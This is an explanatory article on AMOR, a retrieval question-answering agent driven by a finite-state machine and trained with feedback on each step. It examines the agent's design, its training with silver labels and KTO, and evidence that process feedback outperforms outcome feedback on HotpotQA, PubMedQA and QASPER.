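# AMOR: a question-answering agent trained by feedback on its intermediate steps

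## What is AMOR, and how does it answer a question?

AMOR, an "adaptable modular knowledge agent", is a program that answers questions by searching a collection of documents and reading what it finds. An *agent* here is a program in which a language model (an AI system that produces text) chooses and carries out a series of steps to complete a task. AMOR's steps are searches and judgments about what the searches return. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The six authors came from Tsinghua University in Beijing and Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company. Guan posted the paper's first version in February 2024 and a revised one that October.

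The team wanted such an agent to follow an explicit reasoning logic, adapt to the field in which people use it, and let people correct it at each step, not only at the end. They thought few earlier agents, if any, did all three.

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, and some of its answers are false. A common remedy is retrieval, in which a search tool picks passages from a *knowledge base*, here a body of text, and the program adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The simplest version searches once, using the question as the query.

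Many questions take more than one search to answer. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) collected about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia, most of which require a reader to combine information from more than one document. Such questions are called *multi-hop*. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to learn that he is Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. Other questions in the set compare two people or things. The crowd workers who wrote the questions also marked the sentences that support each answer. Passages that annotators mark in this way are called a question's *gold evidence*.

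*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of a particular job. AMOR is fine-tuned twice, first on public datasets and then on its own attempts in the target field, which someone has to judge. With *outcome feedback*, that person judges only the end result, and every step is trained on that judgment. *Process feedback* means judging and training each step separately, which is practical only if the agent works in steps that a person can tell apart.

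### Free-form reasoning and fixed pipelines

Many search agents of the time followed the pattern in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model writes a free-form thought, then an action such as a search, then reads the result, and repeats these steps until it chooses to finish. Nothing outside the model constrains the order of the steps or the content of a thought, which makes the pattern easy to apply to new tasks. But when Yao and colleagues checked a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand, they attributed 47 percent of the failures to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Free-form thoughts are also awkward to correct. Guan and colleagues show a failed ReAct run in which several thoughts each mix right and wrong statements, so a reviewer could not simply mark one of those thoughts right or wrong.

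*Agent Lumos* (Yin, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) instead splits the work into modules. A planning module writes subgoals, a grounding module turns each subgoal into tool calls, and an execution module runs the calls, always in that order. Guan and colleagues object that if a search returns nothing relevant, Lumos has to answer from the irrelevant passages anyway. This is slightly unfair to the iterative variant of Lumos, in which the planner receives the result of one subgoal before it writes the next and could in principle ask again. Still, no module in Lumos is dedicated to checking whether a document is relevant. AMOR keeps the specialized modules and adds such checks, and each result leads to a different next step.

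### The machine

The device that makes this possible is a *finite-state machine*: a fixed set of states with a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the result just produced. Guan and colleagues define theirs as a quadruple {S, M, E, μ}:

- S is the set of states, from an initial state s₀ to a final one. Each state also holds variables, such as the question and the evidence so far.
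- M is the set of modules, one per state. A module is either a search tool or the language model doing one narrow job.
- E is the set of all outputs that the modules can produce.
- μ: S × E → S is the transition function, which takes the current state and the module's output and gives the next state.

The program runs the module of the current state, applies μ to the output, and repeats until it reaches the final state, whose output is the answer. It records each state and what the language model produced there, so a person can later review and correct the record. "Finite" refers only to the number of states, since the lists they carry can grow during a run.

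For μ to work, the program needs an unambiguous signal from a model that writes ordinary text. The signal is a *branch token*, a label such as [RELEVANT] at the start of the output. The model picks the label, and rules that people wrote in advance settle where it leads. AMOR has seven states:

| State | Module | Run by | Input | Output and next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Decompose | Language model | Main question, solved sub-queries with their answers | [NEXT] and a new sub-query: to SearchDoc. [FINISH]: to Complete |
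| s₁ | SearchDoc | Search tool | Sub-query | Snippet of the best-matching document: to Judge |
| s₂ | Judge | Language model | Main question, solved sub-queries, current sub-query, snippet | [RELEVANT]: to SearchPsg. [IRRELEVANT]: to NextDoc |
| s₃ | NextDoc | Search tool | Ranked list from the same search | Next snippet: to Judge. Nothing left: to Decompose |
| s₄ | SearchPsg | Search tool | Sub-query, current document | Three passages from that document: to Answer |
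| s₅ | Answer | Language model | Main question, solved sub-queries, current sub-query, passages | [ANSWERABLE], an answer and its source passage: to Decompose. [UNANSWERABLE]: to NextDoc |
| s₆ | Complete | Language model | Main question, stored evidence passages | Final answer: stop |

The division between SearchDoc and SearchPsg copies how people use a search engine, skimming short snippets to find a promising page and then searching within it. Both tools use Contriever, an existing retrieval model.

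SearchDoc and NextDoc together provide at most ten documents per sub-query. If none of them yields an answer, the program writes "No Answer" beside the sub-query, stores the top-ranked snippet as evidence, and returns to Decompose instead of ending the run. Complete may therefore receive a passage that Judge labeled irrelevant, along with an instruction to answer only from the passages provided.

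Complete receives only the main question and the stored passages, not the answers to the sub-queries. A wrong intermediate answer can therefore misdirect the next search or bring in the wrong passage, but it does not enter the final answer directly.

### One question from start to finish

The prompts that Guan and colleagues wrote for models without fine-tuning include several worked examples based on one HotpotQA question, which asks whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. Together, these examples show most of the steps in a run. The few missing steps are filled in here from the transition rules, so this is the path the designers intended, not a log of an actual run.

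The machine starts in Decompose with the main question and an empty list of solved sub-queries. The model returns [NEXT] and a sub-query about when *Arthur's Magazine* started. SearchDoc returns a snippet from the Wikipedia article on *Arthur's Magazine*, with the dates 1844–1846 near the beginning. Judge labels it [RELEVANT], and SearchPsg retrieves three passages from the same article. Only the middle one gives the dates; the others cover an author's other works and the wide reprinting of the magazine's articles. Answer returns [ANSWERABLE], the answer "1844-1846" and the number of that passage. The program adds the sub-query and its answer to the list, stores the passage as evidence, and goes back to Decompose.

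With one sub-query solved, the model returns [NEXT] again with a sub-query about when *First for Women* was started. SearchDoc returns a snippet from an article on the history of women's magazines. The snippet gives the founding date of a different magazine, a British title from 1693, so Judge labels it [IRRELEVANT] and the machine moves to NextDoc, which fetches the next document on the ranked list. If that document is the article on *First for Women*, Judge labels it [RELEVANT], SearchPsg retrieves its passages, and Answer returns [ANSWERABLE] with the year 1989 and the passage that contains it.

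Back in Decompose, the list now holds both dates, and the model returns [FINISH]. Complete receives the main question and the two stored passages and returns "Arthur's Magazine".

That makes fourteen steps, nine by the language model and five by the search tools. Yao and colleagues use the same question in their ReAct prompt, with an ideal run written by a person. That run consists of a thought announcing the plan, a search for each magazine, and a closing action. It is much shorter than AMOR's and contains no failed search. If a search had returned the article on women's magazines, the model would have had to notice the problem in a free-form thought and decide what to do. AMOR makes this check every time and gives the result as a single label that a reviewer can mark right or wrong.

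Actual runs were even longer, averaging 19.3 steps on HotpotQA when AMOR used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The experiments allowed at most two sub-queries, and a run with two takes twelve steps if nothing goes wrong. The extra steps must come from the loop through NextDoc, so detours like the one in the example were evidently common.

### What the machine gains without fine-tuning

To test the design by itself, Guan and colleagues ran it on existing models using only prompts, without further training. Besides HotpotQA, they used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical yes/no questions that they paired with a knowledge base of 274,000 research abstracts, and QASPER, in which each question concerns a single long paper on language processing. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 measures word overlap with it. One-step retrieval means searching once,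 using the question itself as the query.

| Model | Method | HotpotQA EM | PubMedQA accuracy | QASPER EM | QASPER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ReAct | 12.2 | 61.8 | 6.0 | 19.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | AMOR | 26.0 | 62.9 | 4.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | One-step retrieval | 33.4 | 72.6 | 6.8 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | ReAct | 30.8 | 58.2 | 5.8 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | AMOR | 39.6 | 68.8 | 10.0 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 | ReAct | 42.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 | 26.2 |
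| GPT-4 | AMOR | 55.2 | 80.0 | 11.5 | 37.4 |

AMOR beats ReAct nearly everywhere. Guan and colleagues report average relative gains across the datasets of 41.9 percent with Llama-2-7B (a small open model from Meta), 32.1 percent with GPT-3.5 and 41.2 percent with GPT-4. The Llama-2-7B figure is misleading because almost all of the gain comes from HotpotQA, where the score more than doubled. With the same model, the score on PubMedQA rose by 1.1 points, about five questions out of 445, and the exact-match score on QASPER fell from 6.0 to 4.5. That drop is about six questions out of 382, and the F1 score rose, so it is weak evidence of harm.

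On PubMedQA with GPT-3.5, AMOR scored 68.8, below the 72.6 of one-step retrieval, which searches only once. This is likely because each PubMedQA question rests on one abstract, which can often be found using the question alone, so further steps only add chances for error. One-step retrieval also beat ReAct on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, which makes ReAct a rather weak baseline. AMOR's lead on HotpotQA is 6.2 points over one-step retrieval, compared with 8.8 over ReAct. The paper reports no one-step result for GPT-4.

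With GPT-4, AMOR scored 55.2 on HotpotQA against 42.0 for ReAct, but the two were tested under different conditions. The ReAct score comes from Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, who gave their agent Google search and used the GPT-4 of mid-2023. AMOR searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia with Contriever and ran on a later version of GPT-4. Each team also drew its own random sample of 500 questions. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from these differences rather than from the state machine, though it is hard to say which agent they favored. The PubMedQA comparison, 80.0 against 62.1, is better evidence because Guan and colleagues gave every agent the same retriever there.

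AMOR also scored higher than ReAct on PubMedQA and QASPER while processing less text. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. With GPT-4, ReAct used an average of 19,000 tokens per question on PubMedQA, and AMOR used 7,700. On QASPER, the averages were 25,300 and 6,300. A ReAct agent feeds its whole growing history of thoughts, actions and results back into the model at every step. An AMOR module receives only the variables it needs. For example, when Judge looks at a new snippet, its input doesn't include the passages from earlier sub-queries.

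### The cap on sub-queries

In all these experiments, Guan and colleagues limited how many sub-queries Decompose could issue. They set the limit to the largest number of gold evidence passages for any question in the dataset, which is two for HotpotQA and one each for PubMedQA and QASPER. AMOR goes to Complete when it reaches the limit.

With a limit of one, Decompose can do little more than turn the question into a search query. Any gains AMOR makes on PubMedQA and QASPER therefore come from checking documents, moving past bad ones and picking out the right passage. Only HotpotQA tests whether the model can break a question into parts, and it allows at most two. Most of its questions do seem to require this, since Yang and colleagues found that 92 percent of a sample from the set that supplied AMOR's test questions were multi-hop.

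The limit also helps AMOR somewhat, because it sets in advance how many pieces of evidence a question can need. A dataset's annotators know this number, but nobody would know it for questions from, say, a hospital's staff. ReAct had a general allowance of twenty actions. The limit also hides a possible weakness, since the transition rules alone don't stop Decompose from issuing sub-queries forever.

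### A person has to design it

Guan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a human has to design the machine. Its seven states suit questions that a text search can answer. For another kind of task, someone has to work out new states, modules and transitions, which they describe in their conference slides as "Driven by Expert Knowledge".

The first version of the paper gave two rules for designing the modules, which the October revision leaves out. First, each module should have a single responsibility. Guan and colleagues advised splitting the task until the model does each part well or until even human experts would struggle to split it further. Second, each module should depend on as few earlier steps as possible, which accounts for the savings in tokens. Because a stronger model can do larger parts well, a machine designed for Llama-2 may split the task more finely than a newer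 model needs.

Changing an existing machine is easier than designing a new one. In one experiment, Guan and colleagues added a state to look up similar questions with known answers just before Complete. They redirected the [FINISH] branch to the new state, gave Complete the retrieved examples as additional input, and fine-tuned a model to perform Complete's task using them. They hoped that language models would eventually design whole machines for new tasks. *MetaAgent* (2025) presents a framework that does this automatically and also uses a language model to check pairs of states and merge redundant ones.

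Agents of this type also have all their states before a run begins and cannot add one in response to what they find, as *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out. Automatic design does not change this. If a question turns out to need a calculation over a table, AMOR has no state for it. Letting the model reason more freely inside each state may be part of the answer. The agents in *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computational simulations, use ReAct within each state, while a finite-state machine controls the moves between states.

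## How is AMOR trained from feedback on single steps?

Guan and colleagues fine-tune a Llama-2 model in two rounds. The *warm-up* trains it on public datasets, and *adaptation* then trains it on its own attempts in the target field.

### Warm-up: one question, many examples

Small open models performed poorly as agents in 2023. A common remedy was to train them to imitate GPT-4's full runs on many questions, but those runs were often flawed. Guan and colleagues train each module without full runs. A module needs only a few variables, so they can fill these in from a dataset's annotations and train the module on the result.

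For this they need the final answer to a question, its sub-queries with their answers, and the gold passage for each sub-query. The Radiohead question isn't part of the warm-up data, but it shows how the recipe works. Its two sub-queries would be who the singer and songwriter of Radiohead is (Thom Yorke) and when Thom Yorke was born (7 October 1968). The recipe turns them into these examples:

- **Decompose** gets three. With nothing solved, the target output is [NEXT] and the first sub-query. With the first one solved, it is [NEXT] and the second. With both solved, it is [FINISH].
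- **Judge** gets several per sub-query. For the birth date, the gold passage from the article on Yorke has the target [RELEVANT]. So does any other passage from that article, because Judge has to recognize a promising document from a fragment of it. A passage that SearchDoc finds in a different article has the target [IRRELEVANT].
- **Answer** gets two kinds per sub-query. If the passages from the article include the gold one, the target is [ANSWERABLE], the date and the number of that passage. If they don't, it is [UNANSWERABLE]. The passages come in random order, so their position gives nothing away.
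- **Complete** gets one: the main question and both gold passages, with the final answer as the target.

Some of these labels will be wrong. For example, an article about the band might also give Yorke's birth date, but the recipe would still label it irrelevant. The inputs are also unrealistic, since every earlier sub-query in them has its correct answer. The model therefore gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes until adaptation, when it works from its own earlier outputs.

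From the examples that the recipe produced, Guan and colleagues drew a random sample of 50,000, with a set number for each module and branch token:

| Source | Decompose | Judge | Answer | Complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Musique | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| NaturalQuestions | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 9,000 |
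| BoolQ | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 16,000 | 11,500 | 12,500 | 50,000 |

2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique consist of multi-hop questions, so they supply most of the examples for Decompose. NaturalQuestions and BoolQ contain simpler questions, and those in BoolQ have yes/no answers.

The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes the loss

L₁ = −E[λₘ log π(ŷ | ŝ)]

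Here ŝ is the input to module m, ŷ is the target output, and π(ŷ | ŝ) is the probability the model gives that output. E is the average over all examples, and λₘ is the weight for module m, which Guan and colleagues set to 1 throughout. The loss falls as the target outputs become more probable.

Warm-up alone raised AMOR's exact-match score on HotpotQA from 26.0 to 33.6 with Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 62.9 to 73.4, although none of the four sources is biomedical.

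### Separate layers for each module

A model like Llama-2 is a stack of *blocks*. Each block has an attention layer, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward layer, which then processes each token by itself. In the last quarter of AMOR's blocks, each of the four modules has its own feed-forward layer. These four layers start as copies of the original layer, and training makes them differ. The modules share the rest of the network.

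This is a variant of the *mixture of experts*, a design in which a block has several feed-forward layers, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses among them. Normally the router learns to choose an expert based only on the text. In AMOR, the router also receives the index of the current module, which determines which expert is used, as Guan and colleagues explain in their slides.

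AMOR's extra feed-forward layers add about 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to Llama-2-7B's original 6.74 billion. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, and each of the last 8 gets three extra copies of its feed-forward layer. That makes 24 copies of about 135 million parameters each. The new total of about 9.98 billion matches the size of the adapted model that Guan and colleagues released. Four separate models would need about 27 billion. Since only one expert per block runs at a time, AMOR needs more memory than plain Llama-2-7B but hardly any more computation per token.

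The modules are therefore only partly separate. Training on an output of Judge changes Judge's expert layers and all the shared layers, but not the other modules' expert layers. Because the shared layers change, a correction to one module can still help or harm the other three.

### Explore, collect feedback, train

Adaptation starts with exploration, in which the warmed-up model tries to answer every question in the target dataset's training set (2,000 questions for HotpotQA, 401 for PubMedQA and 700 for QASPER).

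Next comes the feedback. For each output yₖ of the language model, a reviewer gives a judgment fₖ, which is "right", "wrong" or a corrected version of the output. A simple rule turns this into a target output and a reward:

| Feedback | Target output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" | The model's own output yₖ | 1 |
| "Wrong" | The model's own output yₖ | 0 |
| A correction | The corrected output fₖ | 1 |

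For example, suppose Judge labels the snippet on the history of women's magazines [RELEVANT] and the reviewer changes the label to [IRRELEVANT]. The model then trains on the corrected label with a reward of 1. If Decompose writes a useless sub-query and the reviewer only marks it "wrong", the sub-query stays in the training data with a reward of 0, as an example of what to avoid.

Finally, the model trains on these records for two passes. In the main experiments, Guan and colleagues ran this cycle once, so all the training data came from the warmed-up model.

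### Labels computed from gold evidence

At about twenty steps per run, more than half of them by the language model, 2,000 HotpotQA questions yield over 20,000 outputs to judge. Guan and colleagues couldn't afford to have people do this for all their experiments. In most of them they used *silver feedback*, which a program computes from the gold passages and reference answers that the datasets already contain:

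| Module | Output | Silver feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | [NEXT] and a sub-query | "Right" if a search with the sub-query finds a document that contains gold evidence, otherwise "wrong" |
| Decompose | [FINISH] | "Right" if AMOR has collected all the gold passages, otherwise "wrong" |
| Judge | Either label | [RELEVANT] if the document contains a gold passage, otherwise [IRRELEVANT] |
| Answer | [ANSWERABLE], an answer and a passage | "Right" if the passage is a gold one, otherwise "wrong" |
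| Answer | [UNANSWERABLE] | "Right" if none of the passages is a gold one, otherwise "wrong" |
| Complete | Final answer | The reference answer if AMOR has collected all the gold passages, otherwise "wrong" |

Because Judge has only two possible labels, the program can always supply the correct one, so every Judge example has a reward of 1. Feedback on Decompose and Answer is just "right" or "wrong", without a correction.

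These rules mostly test whether AMOR found the right passages. None of them checks the answer to a sub-query, even though the next search depends on that answer. If Answer cites a gold passage but misreads it, its output still counts as "right".

One of the paper's examples shows how the silver rules can accept bad reasoning. The warmed-up model had to say whether the bands Skin Yard and Ostava were both from the U.S. It asked which band Skin Yard had "been part in" and answered "Soundgarden", then asked the same about Ostava and answered "Ladytron". Its final answer, "no", was correct. Guan and colleagues say the run had the right evidence but a wrong reasoning process, and they use it to argue against judging by outcomes. But if the evidence was right, their silver rules would also accept these sub-queries and sub-answers, and adaptation would reinforce them. A human annotator following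 the paper's instructions should reject them, because the annotator has to judge whether the sub-query is reasonable and the sub-answer is correct.

The silver labels for [FINISH] and Complete also depend on earlier steps, so a correct output is sometimes labeled wrong because of an earlier step. For example, if Answer cites a passage that contains the needed fact but isn't the one the annotators marked, Complete may give the correct final answer and still be labeled wrong.

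### Turning the labels into training

The October 2024 version of the paper gives this loss for adaptation:

L₂ = −E[λₘ (oₖ − β log(π(ỹₖ | sₖ) / π₀(ỹₖ | sₖ)))]

Here sₖ is the input at step k, ỹₖ is the target output and oₖ is its reward. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a fixed copy of the warmed-up model. The second term penalizes moving away from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

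Reward minus a penalty of this kind is the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback. There the model produces new outputs during training, so its average reward rises when it produces good outputs more often. AMOR's outputs are already recorded, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. Since training can't change these rewards, the reward term has no gradient, meaning that it gives no direction in which to adjust the parameters. Minimizing the remaining penalty on the recorded outputs would make all of them less probable, including the right ones.

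The formula therefore describes the goal but can't serve as the training rule. Guan and colleagues write that it requires a specialized method, and they use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for outputs that people have marked as good or bad. The better-known direct preference optimization (DPO) needs both a better and a worse output for the same input. AMOR's records contain one output per input and a verdict on it, so KTO suits them. In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters.

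KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge a result as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. For an input x and an output y, the method first measures how much more probable the output has become since training began:

r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

It then compares r with a reference point z₀ and computes a value v:

- for a good output, v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀))
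- for a bad output, v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad outputs count, respectively, and the loss for each example is its weight minus v. The reference point z₀ represents how far the model has moved from its starting point overall. The program estimates z₀ from mismatched pairs, which combine each input with another example's output, and sets any negative estimate to zero.

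Take the default settings, with β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, and suppose that z₀ is 0.1 partway through training. Suppose also that the warmed-up model gave a certain output of Answer a probability of 0.2. The loss now depends on the verdict and on where that probability has gone:

| Verdict on the output | Probability now | r | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.485 |
| "Right" | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.520 |
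| "Wrong" | 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.480 |
| "Wrong" | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.515 |

In the first row, r is the logarithm of 0.4/0.2, or 0.69. Subtracting z₀ leaves 0.59, multiplying by β gives 0.059, and σ(0.059) is 0.515, so the loss is 0.485. In the third row, z₀ − r is 0.79, σ(0.079) is 0.520, and the loss is 0.480. Training lowers the loss, so it makes "right" outputs more probable and "wrong" ones less so. Ethayarajh's team explain that z₀ keeps the model from lowering the loss through crude changes. If the model makes a good output more probable in a crude way that also changes its other outputs, z₀ rises along with r and the gain disappears.

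The curve of σ is flat at both ends, so an example with an extreme r has almost no effect on the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this can protect the model from mislabeled examples, which silver feedback certainly contains. It can also prevent the model from learning from correct examples that are hard.

Guan and colleagues combine KTO with a maximum-likelihood term, the same kind of loss as in the warm-up. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, also applies KTO below the level of the whole answer, to single transitions between reasoning steps.

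### How much the layers and KTO add

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, had neither the separate layers nor KTO. All four modules shared one ordinary network. Guan and colleagues discarded the outputs marked "wrong" and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For the October revision they tested what each change contributed, using Llama-2-7B and silver feedback on each step. "Supervised" here means training only on outputs with a reward of 1:

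| Network | Training method | HotpotQA EM | PubMedQA accuracy | QASPER EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Supervised | 41.4 | 78.2 | 17.8 |
| Standard mixture of experts | Supervised | 41.6 | 78.8 | 17.5 |
| Module-specific layers | Supervised | 43.2 | 79.3 | 18.6 |
| Module-specific layers | KTO | 45.8 | 81.1 | 19.1 |

The scores in the first row match AMOR's main results in the February version, so that row is in effect the original method.

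The standard mixture of experts has the same added layers but no module index, and it did no better on HotpotQA than the ordinary network, so extra parameters alone evidently don't help much. Supplying the index added 1.6 points, and KTO added another 2.6. These gains are only 8 and 13 questions out of 500, and either could be partly luck. But luck is a less likely explanation because the two versions with module-specific layers score higher than the others on all three datasets, and KTO beats supervised training on all three. Guan and colleagues credit KTO's advantage to its use of the "wrong" outputs. That is plausible, though KTO also weights the "right" ones differently than supervised training does. They didn't try KTO on the ordinary network, so it's unclear whether its gain depends on the separate layers.

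Both changes matter less than adaptation itself. The February version used an ordinary network and the simplest possible form of feedback training, and adaptation still raised its HotpotQA score from 30.4 after warm-up to 41.4, a gain of 11.0 points. In the October version, the score rose from 33.6 to 45.8, a gain of 12.2. A team copying the approach could start with the February method and lose only a few points.

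### Further rounds bring no gain

After one round of adaptation, the improved model could explore again and learn from its new mistakes. Guan and colleagues tried three rounds on HotpotQA. When the model explored the same questions each time, its exact-match score was 45.8 after the first round, 45.4 after the second and 45.2 after the third. With different questions in each round, the score fell from 45.8 to 45.2 and stayed there. The scores in the February version didn't improve either. They were 41.4, 41.0 and 41.4 on the same questions, and fell slightly from 41.4 to 40.0 on different ones.

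They conclude that one round may be enough. A single round of feedback costs less, but this conclusion doesn't fit well with the hope, expressed in the February version, that agents like AMOR would keep evolving after people put them to use. If the model still had something to learn from this kind of feedback, new questions should have helped. Llama-2-7B or the search tool may have reached its limit. The silver labels may also be the cause, since a model that already finds the gold passages learns little more from rules that mainly check whether it found them. More rounds with human feedback would help to distinguish these explanations, but the multi-round experiments used only silver labels.

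Training one module further did help a little. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a separate Llama-2-7B for the Complete module on 6,000 examples built from HotpotQA's training set, then replaced the adapted module with it. This raised the score from 45.8 to 46.4, or three more questions out of 500.

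## Did process feedback beat outcome feedback in AMOR's experiments?

Process feedback led to higher scores than outcome feedback on all three datasets. However, the outcome feedback in these experiments was unusual, and its rules would give one module many false labels.

Guan and colleagues compared three versions of the agent. One had only the warm-up, and the other two were then adapted, one with outcome feedback and one with process feedback. Both adapted versions learned from the warmed-up model's attempts at the same training questions, and a program computed both kinds of feedback. HotpotQA supplied 2,000 training questions and 500 test questions, PubMedQA 401 and 445, and QASPER 700 and 382.

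| Model | Version | HotpotQA EM | PubMedQA accuracy | QASPER EM | QASPER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Warm-up only | 33.6 | 73.4 | 11.1 | 23.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Outcome feedback | 40.8 | 77.5 | 9.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Process feedback | 45.8 | 81.1 | 19.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Warm-up only | 36.8 | 74.6 | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Outcome feedback | 42.4 | 80.1 | 9.9 | 26.5 |
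| Llama-2-13B | Process feedback | 48.6 | 82.2 | 18.1 | 38.0 |

Guan and colleagues rank process feedback first, outcome feedback second and warm-up alone last. This order doesn't hold for exact match on QASPER, where outcome feedback lowered the score below its warm-up level. The 7B model had only six or seven fewer exact matches, and its F1 score rose, so the drop could be chance. The 13B model had about 20 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. Outcome feedback also lowered the exact-match score for both models in the February version of the paper.

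A baseline Llama-2-7B model that searches only once, fine-tuned on the same datasets, scored 34.8 on HotpotQA, 75.3 on PubMedQA and 11.0 on QASPER. Its HotpotQA score is slightly higher than AMOR's after the warm-up, which includes no HotpotQA questions. AMOR beat the baseline on HotpotQA by 6 points with outcome feedback and by 11 points with process feedback. On QASPER, AMOR with outcome feedback did no better than the baseline, so the state machine helped there only with process feedback.

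Process feedback also helped when AMOR used other search tools. It raised the HotpotQA score from 31.2 to 41.4 with Agent Lumos's tools, and from 32.0 to 43.0 with those of AgentLM, a fine-tuned ReAct-style agent. Guan and colleagues didn't try outcome feedback in these tests.

### Could the gap be chance?

The 5-point gap on HotpotQA with the 7B model is 25 questions out of 500. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n questions:

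SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 45.8 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 4.4 points in each direction.

When two models answer the same questions, the error of the difference between them depends on how often they disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this error is usually about as large as the error of a single score. By this rule of thumb, the true gap on HotpotQA lies somewhere between 0.6 and 9.4 points. The same calculation for each model and dataset gives:

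| Lead of process over outcome feedback | HotpotQA EM | PubMedQA accuracy | QASPER EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 (SE 2.2) | 3.6 (SE 1.9) | 9.7 (SE 2.0) |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 (SE 2.2) | 2.1 (SE 1.8) | 8.2 (SE 2.0) |

The lead on QASPER is at least four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two leads on PubMedQA are each less than twice their standard error, and neither would be convincing alone, but all six leads favor the same kind of feedback.

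Guan and colleagues report that the process version beat its baselines at p < 0.01 in a sign test, which counts only the questions where two models disagree, meaning exactly one of them is right. They list the outcome version among the baselines. A lead of 25 questions passes that test only if the two versions disagree on at most about 90 of the 500 HotpotQA questions. Wang's rule gives about 125 for a typical pair of models, but two versions of one warmed-up model may well disagree less often, so the reported result is plausible.

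These errors account for the choice of test questions but not for the random seed used in training, which, as Wang notes, can also change a model's score. The paper gives only one score per version. The closest thing to a repeat is the February version, in which the team used an ordinary network and a simpler training method. Process feedback also beat outcome feedback in all six comparisons there, including by 41.4 to 37.0 on HotpotQA with the 7B model. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

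### Better searches, not only better answers

To see what each kind of feedback improved, Guan and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of the gold passages that AMOR collected. An expert also judged every output of the language model on 50 HotpotQA questions. The results for the 7B model, in percent, were:

| Measure | Warm-up only | Outcome feedback | Process feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on HotpotQA | 41.1 | 40.2 | 53.5 |
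| Recall on PubMedQA | 69.2 | 70.0 | 79.8 |
| Recall on QASPER | 27.5 | 27.5 | 41.9 |
| Correct outputs of Decompose | 59.5 | 61.2 | 73.0 |
| Correct outputs of Judge | 95.3 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Correct outputs of Answer | 77.2 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Correct outputs of Complete | 32.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 |

Outcome feedback raised the HotpotQA score by 7.2 points but left recall, the share of the evidence that the agent found, almost unchanged. Guan and colleagues suggest that the gain came from Complete, the module that writes the final answer. The expert's judgments fit this, since only Complete improved much. Process feedback also improved Complete, and it taught the model to write better sub-queries and pick better passages, with recall rising by 10 to 14 points.

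Both versions improved at writing final answers because Complete gets the same labels under either kind of feedback, and these include the reference answers. Much of the apparent benefit of outcome feedback is therefore probably ordinary training on reference answers. The two versions differ only in how they label sub-queries, Judge's verdicts and Answer's outputs.

Fifty questions is a small sample. The Complete module produces one output per question, so its rise from 44 to 50 percent is a difference of three questions. The other modules produce several outputs per question, but these are related, and Miller warns that treating related items as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. The recall figures are stronger evidence because they come from the full test sets.

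The agent still made many errors after adapting to process feedback. When Guan and colleagues separately checked these errors, they found a faulty sub-query in 44 percent of cases and a faulty final answer in 48 percent.

### What counted as outcome feedback

Outcome feedback usually means that someone checks whether the final answer is correct. In AMOR's experiments, a run counts as a success if it collected all the gold passages, whatever the answer. A run that reaches the correct answer through a passage the annotators didn't mark is a failure, and a run that finds everything but answers wrongly is a success. The program then labels every step from that one verdict:

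| Output | Process feedback | Outcome feedback after a success | Outcome feedback after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-query from Decompose | "Right" if the search finds a document with gold evidence | "Right" | "Wrong" |
| Verdict from Judge | The correct label, according to the gold passages | Judge's own label | The opposite of Judge's label |
| Output of Answer | "Right" or "wrong", according to the gold passages | "Right" | "Wrong" |
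| Final answer from Complete | Reference answer if AMOR found all gold passages, otherwise "wrong" | Reference answer | "Wrong" |

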